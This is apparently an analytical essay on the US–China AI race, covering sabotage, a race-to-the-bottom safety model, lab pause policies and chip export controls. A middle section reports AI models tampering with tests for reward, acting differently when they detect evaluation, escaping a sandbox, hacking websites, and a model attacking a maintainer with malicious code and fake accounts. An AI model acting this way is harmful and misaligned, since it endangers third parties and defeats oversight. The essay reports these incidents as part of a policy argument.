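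The objection about the number of targets is weaker. Pimpale considers today's leading AI projects quite vulnerable to cyberattacks and physical attacks, and a saboteur can benefit without destroying all of a country's data centres. If sabotage delayed the leader's speed-up by three months, the lag in the example would fall from seven months to four, and the largest lead from 70 months to 40. A modest delay could help a close follower a lot, but it would help a country two years behind much less, because the leader could repair the damage and still be far ahead.

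Sabotage of that kind would probably delay a race more often than it prevented one. The leader would spread its computing over more sites, hide its most important work and perhaps retaliate. Mazarr prefers what he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own hard to disable in case the promise fails. This depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, as he expects. If progress suddenly became ten times faster, the leader's promise not to exploit its advantage might not reassure anyone.

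### When might a country start a war over AI?

Sabotage could lead to a preventive war, in which a country attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three ways this might happen and concludes that the probability is low. It finds that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

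The worked example helps explain why. Before the leader speeds up, the follower has to weigh the certainty of war against a danger that might never arrive. Once the leader has the technology, it knows what the technology lets it do and that its advantage will stop growing when the follower reaches the same stage. If the leader ever intends to attack, the obvious time is in the months before the follower speeds up. The officers who wanted to strike the Soviet Union reasoned much the same way.

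*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons to expect restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. But clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could change their minds. In the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a much smaller shift in power than the one Aschenbrenner describes.

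What leaders believe about AI may therefore matter more than what it can do. Drawing on *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the RAND paper, the newsletter Import AI argues that experts who persuade governments that AI will transform the balance of power may help them prepare, but may also make them more willing to attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about how large or how close the danger is could strengthen the pressure for preventive action or discourage leaders from taking great risks.

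Taiwan is the most likely place for these fears to turn into fighting, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China already claims it. Dan Wang objects that Beijing has wanted Taiwan for about seven decades, since long before anyone cared about AI chips, and that nobody can expect a chip factory seized by force to work. But a country that only wanted to slow its rival would not need working factories. Chinese companies already get far fewer of Taiwan's best chips than American companies do, so they would lose less if production stopped.

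## Can anyone win with AI that is not safe?

The argument that superintelligence is the finish line depends on whoever builds it being able to control it. If the builder loses control, being first is no advantage, because the system meant to defeat the country's rivals would threaten the country itself.

Safety can affect a race in three ways. Testing a model for months can put a developer behind if its rivals spend that time training the next one. Hegseth was thinking of this delay when he wrote that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Safety is necessary for winning if an unsafe system would hurt its owner more than coming second would. Customers and allies may also pay for safety, as they do with cars and medicines.

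How much safety matters depends on what winning means. A company can win market share with a chatbot that sometimes invents facts, since most of its mistakes do little harm and users can check the answers. A weapon that attacks the wrong targets does far more damage, but an army can withdraw it. Nobody may be able to withdraw a superintelligence, so if winning means building one, safety is a condition of winning. OpenAI accepts this in principle. Business Today's *ChatGPT turns 4* describes an essay OpenAI published at the end of November 2026, in which the company says it would rather not build superintelligence at all than hand humanity's future to something people cannot control.

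### Why models do things their developers don't want

Alignment is difficult because developers do not write a model's aims into it directly. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. For example, if a developer rewards a coding model each time its program passes a set of tests, the model can earn the reward either by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests.

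*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, points out that many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers cannot tell from the behaviour which aim a model has acquired. The model might act quite differently in a new situation. Frontier models can also often tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behaviour in response.

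A misaligned system can be dangerous without being hostile or conscious. More resources and a better chance of survival would help it achieve almost any goal, so it might resist being switched off simply because that would stop its work. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

In a well-documented test in July 2026, a leading model ignored limits that it apparently understood. The UK's AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Its researchers later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just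 as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they have improved.

Other developers have had similar trouble. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where a company runs a model it does not fully trust. Tahiti Infos writes in *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have reported since July that models in testing did things their developers had not planned or had forbidden. Some broke into websites, so far without significant consequences.

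These incidents show that four of the best-funded developers cannot reliably keep their models within the rules, though they do not show that today's models have lasting aims of their own. A much more capable model could do much more damage by breaking the rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

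### Why a close race leads to cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to show why developers who understand the danger might still neglect safety. It has four rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
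- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is "enmity".

A team with an enmity (e) of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses an enmity of at least 1. The physicist Arthur Compton had a lower enmity. Discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*).

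Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. The follower therefore stays behind as long as:

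s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1.

For example, if the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win with a level just below 0.5. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to the follower, and staying behind is worth 0.4. If the leader lowers its safety level to 0.6, both options are worth 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. The risk of disaster is then 40 percent.

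| Enmity | Disaster risk with a lead of 0.3 | Disaster risk with a lead of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% |

The lead in this model is a fraction of the time complete safety would take, so we can convert it into months only by guessing that time. If complete safety took 12 months, the American lead of about seven months over China would be worth 7/12, or 0.58, and the disaster risk at an enmity of 1 would be 42 percent. If it took two years, the risk would be 71 percent. If it took less than seven months, the leader could complete it without losing the lead.

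The same calculation suggests that a race against a close rival may be riskier than one against a more hostile rival that is further behind. Suppose an American company is only one month ahead of another American company, and that complete safety takes 12 months. Even with an enmity of 0.2, its safety level is 0.42 and the disaster risk is 58 percent. That is higher than the 42 percent from a bitter race against a Chinese rival seven months behind.

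#### Knowledge and the number of rivals

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Their formulas give the following average risks when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
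| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about the competitors' capabilities, including its own, has to weigh a definite loss of safety against a slightly better chance of winning. Once a team learns that a rival is close behind, it has a strong reason to cut corners. The public tests that rank models every week may therefore make developers more reckless. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another or reach an agreement.

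Adding teams usually increases the risk, as it does in the table. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. The winner among many teams is then likely to be a very capable one that did not need to skimp on safety.

#### What the model leaves out

The percentages illustrate incentives and are not forecasts. Teams in the model make one choice and never learn anything, so a leader cannot pause, study its system and start again. Armstrong and colleagues themselves mention that teams might be unsure how safe their systems are or dislike some rivals more than others.

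Uncertainty about whether a system is safe could make the danger greater, because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. If five developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, the chance that at least one would make the mistake would be 41 percent.

Other omissions from the model make the outlook too bleak. It treats all safety work as a delay, but a commenter on the LessWrong page *AI arms race* points out that developers need some kinds of safety to make AI work well at all. The commenter also suggests adding a government regulator to the model. A leader could also make a rival's AI safer without falling behind by publishing a good alignment method. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country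 wanted the other to have an accident.

### Does the power of superintelligence justify racing?

People who want to race usually argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and conclude that it makes racing more dangerous. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. The AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly to gain such an advantage before rivals caught up. Methods of control that worked on one version might then fail on the next, and researchers would have little time to find new ones.

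They also show how a government could understand this danger and race anyway. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if they hold back, there is a 20 percent chance China will build it. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will choose the 10 percent risk.

That choice depends on high enmity. If the leaders thought Chinese dominance was only half as bad and expected China to keep control of its system, the two options would be equally bad. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent would also change the choice, even at maximum enmity.

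A country that kept control of a superintelligence could still lose what it was trying to protect. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, making a successful coup much more likely. A secret, hurried project would also give the public and the courts little chance to set limits on those people.

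*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that alignment would remove the danger of an AI with the wrong aims but leave other dangers. Someone could use an obedient AI to seize power, or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer controlled the outcome. Courts, legislatures and voters would have to deal with much of this, and they work slowly.

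#### How the payoffs change

Many supporters of racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Critics keep the four possible outcomes but change their values. The table gives the payoffs to one country:

| Outcome | Usual case for racing | *Against racing to AGI* | Katzke and Futerman |
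|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a country should do whatever its rival does, whether that is holding back or racing. They call this a trust dilemma. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10p and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is more than 1/9.

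The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI* give weaker support for restraint. Racing is just as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so any doubt about the rival makes racing the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation has further benefits, such as joint work on safety. If those raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more likely than not to hold back. They caution that the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

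Much therefore depends on how likely the rival is to hold back, which a country can influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race, because they think no real rival is certain to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

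### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of misalignment is a reason to race. He argues that the leader can use some of its lead for extra safety work: "A healthy lead gives us room to maneuver." The race model partly supports him, since a larger lead allows more safety at any level of enmity.

In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, three months of safety work before handing research over to AI would reduce the leader's largest lead from 70 months to 40, as much as three months of sabotage would. The leader would still be well ahead of China.

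A country that gains a lead by racing may need all of that lead to repair the damage racing caused. If each country speeds up in response to the other, both have less time for safety, and the lead may not grow at all. A lead over China is also of limited use to a company whose nearest rival is American. If that company paused for three months, it could lose its place at the front even if the United States stayed ahead.

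The leader must also want to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Supporters of racing can reply that slowing down would not help much, because researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them. Those models can also do some of the research. This is reasonable, and a pause that left researchers with only old models might achieve little. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. They add that testing a model for dangerous abilities is of little use to a company that would lose too much by stopping when the test finds one.

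### Does stopping leave the field to careless developers?

Another reply is that a careful developer does more good by staying in the race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, warns that if one company paused and others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused could also no longer do safety research on the best models.

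Dario Amodei (2026) believes Anthropic can improve its rivals' behaviour too, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When new employees say they joined because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

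The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by trying to lead, Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. If those practices are not good enough, this does more harm than good. Some job applicants may also praise a safety practice mainly because they want to be hired. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less effectively.

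The argument for staying in the race is strongest when a company really is more careful than those that would replace it. But any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will leave the race.

Customers also give developers a reason to be careful, but they mostly pay for safety that benefits them. A business will pay more for an agent that follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes, since errors add up over a long task. It has much less reason to pay for a lower risk of global disaster, because the benefit goes mostly to other people. Some customers even want fewer limits, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. The market may therefore not give developers enough reason to make AI safe.

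### What companies promise, and what they have done

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company, whatever its rivals did, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defends it as the right way to reduce risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

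The current policy has three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will delay if necessary.
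- If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival or behind one. In the race model, the risk is greatest when the lead is small. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to. The commitments are also hard to apply because, as the company admits, it will often know too little about its competitors to be sure which situation it is in.

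The promises to delay may not have applied yet, because they concern highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable, roughly, when it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had not doubled the speed of the company's research.

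The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also takes rivals into account. It allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI could therefore still lower its standards in response to its most careless rival, though not to that rival's level.

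Both companies have since been more cautious than these clauses require. Heath reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training after the sandbox escape and moved resources to safety. Business Today reports that OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. InfoCom reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards.

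Pausing training may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI was so short of compute in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that short of compute loses less by pausing training if it can use some of the chips to serve customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, which suggests that he did not want OpenAI to slow down alone for long.

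Anthropic followed on 30 November. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed the pretraining of new ones by six weeks, until January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. Tahiti Infos adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to safety work and plans to move more than 100 others. Amodei says the decision was not a response to any incident.

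Earlier in the year, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. The pauses show that a leading company can slow down without that help for at least a few weeks. Six weeks is only about a fifth of the American lead over Chinese developers, so a pause of that length is unlikely to let China overtake the United States, but another American company might well overtake Anthropic.

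## Which definitions of winning favour export controls on chips?

Export controls are the US government's main way of lengthening the American lead over China, and their value depends on what the lead is for. A large sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies is a success if winning means market share, but a serious mistake if it means reaching superintelligence first. In the past year, Washington has allowed such sales under one rule and closed a loophole in the controls with another.

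### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, used to refuse by default to let anyone sell China a chip as powerful as Nvidia's H200. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and similar chips. The law firm Covington's note *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a revenue-sharing deal that pays the United States 25 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, the government collects the money as an import duty, because the chips stop in the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan to China.

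The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) requires that a sale not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the buyer screen its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) adds that shipments to China cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers. BIS still bans sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

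BIS approved many more chips for sale to China than China received. Between December 2025 and May 2026, it approved sales of 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). None had arrived by May, and in July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few (Outlook India, 2026, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*).

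Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and gave no reason.

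Two days later the rule on overseas data centres took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is far too few to pretrain a frontier model, so the rule also covers clusters that only run models.

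Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many purchases by American companies.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, a position that surprised many of the companies involved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations. In its announcement, BIS (2026) calls ordinary AI chips "super intelligence (SI) chips".

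#### The bills in Congress

Congress is close to adding three more measures:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. It would also let Congress block licences, much as it can block arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry a way of tracking their location or checking where they are.
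- The Match Act would tighten limits on the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to China. American officials would negotiate with allies first and then impose the controls on foreign companies.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to include the bills in the annual defence bill, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reports. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

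Trump could veto the bill but wants the military spending in it. In Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says Trump will have to sign the bill almost regardless of what else it contains. An advocate of tighter rules estimated a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Scott's approval probably makes that estimate too low.

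Even if all three bills become law, BIS could still license H200s, unless Congress blocked the licence.

### How much would one large sale change?

Suppose American companies delivered all 879,868 approved chips. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and AMD's equivalent does somewhat more, so the batch would provide at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. The batch would add nearly a third to the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use in April.

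The lag formula converts this into time. If a follower's compute changes by a factor of m and nothing else changes, its lag changes by ln m / ln g years. Here g is again the yearly growth factor of the leader's effective compute, which is 24 if both methods and chips improve quickly and 6 if only methods do.

| Change in China's compute | Effect on its lag at g = 24 | Effect at g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
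| It receives all the approved chips (+31%) | 1.0 month shorter | 1.8 months shorter |
| It loses all rented chips (−36%) | 1.7 months longer | 3.0 months longer |
| It loses half its compute | 2.6 months longer | 4.6 months longer |
| It loses all rented and smuggled chips (−52%) | 2.8 months longer | 4.9 months longer |

Halving China's compute is therefore roughly the most that BIS could achieve by enforcing its current rules perfectly.

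These are national averages, and a sale could help one company much more. BIS approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba. If a laboratory with 50,000 H100-equivalents received 75,000 more, its lag would shrink by about three and a half months at g = 24.

The five definitions of winning give these effects very different values:

| What winning means | What the sale would do | Case for refusing it |
|---|---|---|
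| Market share | Sell American chips, some perhaps in place of Huawei's | Weak |
| Wide use | Help Chinese businesses, at little cost to American ones | Weak, unless Americans are short of chips |
| Military advantage | Add little to systems like Maven, but more to large hacking campaigns | Moderate |
| Superintelligence first | Bring China closer just before a small lead might become a large one | Strong if superintelligence is near |
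| Controllable AI | Leave American developers less time for safety work | Depends on how they use the time and how China reacts |

### Would a ban give Huawei a protected market?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has opposed chip bans for years. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him saying in April that to concede the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country." He argues that if Nvidia cannot sell in China, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei. Huawei can then spend the revenue on better chips, while Chinese engineers write software for Huawei's chips and fix their faults. Eventually Huawei could sell a mature system to the rest of the world and take market share from Nvidia there too.

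The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest argument against tighter controls. Similar reasoning lay behind the H200 decision. Tom's Hardware reports that officials seemed to think controlled sales could slow China's push to make its own chips, while the ban on selling newer chips preserved the American lead.

The argument is weak in the short term, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to fill the market. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, a Chinese company that buys an H200 is probably getting an extra chip rather than replacing one of Huawei's. Nvidia also has too few chips to meet demand, so a chip it does not sell to China can usually go to someone else. American companies' share of the world's chips would then be almost the same with or without the sale.

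Beijing itself is also protecting Huawei's market, as the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong show. According to CNA, Chinese officials told companies in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and they wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for running models. Washington's permission to export chips cannot stop Beijing from protecting Huawei if Beijing then refuses them.

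Chinese companies still want to buy from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the controls, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. If those cards arrive, Chinese engineers will have a reason to keep writing software for Nvidia's platform. The United States may therefore keep some influence in China without selling its better training chips.

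Huang's argument is more convincing for the 2030s, when Huawei may have better memory and China may have its own advanced lithography machines. Software written for Huawei's chips now would be valuable then. But if the aim is to keep Huawei small, restricting the tools it needs to expand production is more direct than selling chips to China. A member of Congress who wants American companies to have most of the world market could consistently vote for the Match Act and against the AI Overwatch Act, so that those companies could sell China finished chips while China was denied the means to make its own.

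The November rule is harder to reconcile with that goal, because buyers in Brazil and South-East Asia now need licences for American chips that many of them want for their own use. The exception for American companies partly offsets this by favouring American cloud providers in those countries, but a government that wants to own its data centres may look for another chip supplier.

### When do chips for running models matter more?

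If winning means using AI widely, the useful chips are those that run models in hospitals, factories and offices. As long as both countries can get enough chips, American sales to China can benefit both, because the United States earns money and China gets more out of AI.

The condition about supply matters because AI companies in the United States are short of compute, and a chip serving customers in China cannot serve American customers at the same time. This was the reasoning behind the Gain AI Act, which would have given American companies priority in buying advanced chips. Congress dropped it from the defence bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the best chips should go to American companies.

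H200s might not do much for adoption in China either. If Beijing allows them in mainly for training and keeps Chinese chips for inference, H200 sales would help China's frontier laboratories more than organisations that use AI, such as hospitals. Sales of Nvidia's older H20, which is better suited to running models, would matter more under this definition.

The new limit on rentals also affects adoption. A Chinese company renting a few thousand chips in Malaysia to serve foreign customers would exceed the limit, even if it trains no models there.

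### How few chips does an army need?

Armed forces can do a lot with very few chips. The Pentagon's Maven system processes roughly 4 billion tokens of text a day. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, so that workload takes around 9 × 10^15 operations per second. An H100 working at 30 percent of its rated speed does about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so about 30 of them could handle all the text.

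Even if video took a hundred times as much, the total would be about 3,000 chips, or a third of one percent of the approved batch. Smugglers have already brought far more than 3,000 chips into China, so no realistic export control could deny its armed forces enough chips for a system like Maven.

Checking who buys the chips does not solve this problem either, because a company with no military links could buy them, train a model and publish its weights, and the armed forces could then use the model like anyone else. More than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, including Tencent and Alibaba. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*, the former White House official Chris McGuire reasonably asks whether the Commerce Department did any serious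 security review.

The total number of chips matters more for large hacking campaigns and, over about ten years, for AI that speeds up weapons design or arms production. Someone who expects AI to change war mainly in these ways has a good reason to limit all chip sales. If drones, munitions and quick purchasing will decide the next war, limiting sales will do much less.

### When are a few extra months worth the cost?

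The case for refusing the sale is strongest if winning means reaching superintelligence first. In the example of an intelligence explosion, a seven-month lag grew into a gap equal to 70 months of progress at the old pace. The approved chips would shorten the lag by a month at g = 24 and the largest gap by ten months. Halving China's compute would add 26 months to that gap.

Export controls on chips would still help if China stole the leader's model, because China would need chips to run copies of it as automated researchers. The controls do less to stop distillation.

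Timing is the main uncertainty. Suppose a ban halves China's compute for five years, but pushes it to build so many factories that it then has twice what it would have had otherwise. At g = 24, the ban lengthens China's lag by 2.6 months until late 2031 and shortens it by 2.6 months after that. That exchange is worth making for someone who expects superintelligence in 2028, but not for someone who expects it in 2036.

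The AI Futures Project's forecasts support a ban now, because Huawei would not have time to turn a protected market into a serious challenge if AI beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They also weaken the case for measures that take years to work, such as slowing the construction of Chinese chip factories that would open in the 2030s.

A ban is easier to justify when its costs are small and reversible. If Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers, refusing a sale to China costs the United States little money, and BIS can approve a similar sale a year later. But chips that have reached China will probably stay there. So even someone who thinks a race to superintelligence is fairly unlikely has a reason to favour caution.

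### Does a longer lead make AI safer?

A longer lead gives American developers more time for safety work without letting China overtake them. In the race model from *Racing to the Precipice*, suppose complete safety takes 12 months and the American lead is seven months. If China's enmity (how much it minds an American win) is 0.7, the leader can reach a safety level of 0.83, which leaves a 17 percent risk of disaster. Another 2.6 months of lead would let it complete its safety work and remove that risk.

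But controls may also make China mind an American win more. In this example, if the controls raised China's enmity from 0.7 to 0.96, the risk would return to 17 percent. Nobody can measure enmity this precisely, so the example shows only that a fairly ordinary increase in hostility could cancel the benefit of halving a rival's compute.

China has objected to tighter controls, but they have not ended its contact with the US government. In July, Chinese officials condemned Congress's plan to add the three bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the November rule, the Chinese commerce ministry promised countermeasures without describing them. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect.

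A bigger problem is that export controls on China don't restrain Anthropic's American rivals, so an extra two or three months' lead over Moonshot would not by itself let Anthropic slow down safely.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls have made good chips scarce and expensive in China. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, around three times its price a year earlier, according to CNA. Servers with Blackwell chips, which nobody can legally export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would not pay such prices if they had good substitutes or if smugglers could meet demand.

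Smuggling has still weakened the controls a great deal. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025 came from diverted chips. Huang accepted under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China this way, but maintained that the company had not knowingly broken the law. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that researchers have found a new kind of evidence, numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest developers trained them on Blackwell chips. Chinese companies could also rent Blackwells abroad, so the patterns cannot show whether the chips were in China.

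Closing the rental route seems to be having an effect. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China." Although Tencent has a motive to complain about American rules, its motive to reassure investors makes the admission more credible. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia B300 chips. Samsung and TSMC also stopped some shipments of chips they make for Chinese customers, because the rule also requires licences for more of these chips.

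It is much harder to tell whether controls have kept Chinese models behind. Their lag is now about the same as its average since 2023, even though the American share of new compute has risen. Chinese developers may have made up for the shortage of chips by learning from American models. The lag might also have been much shorter without the controls.

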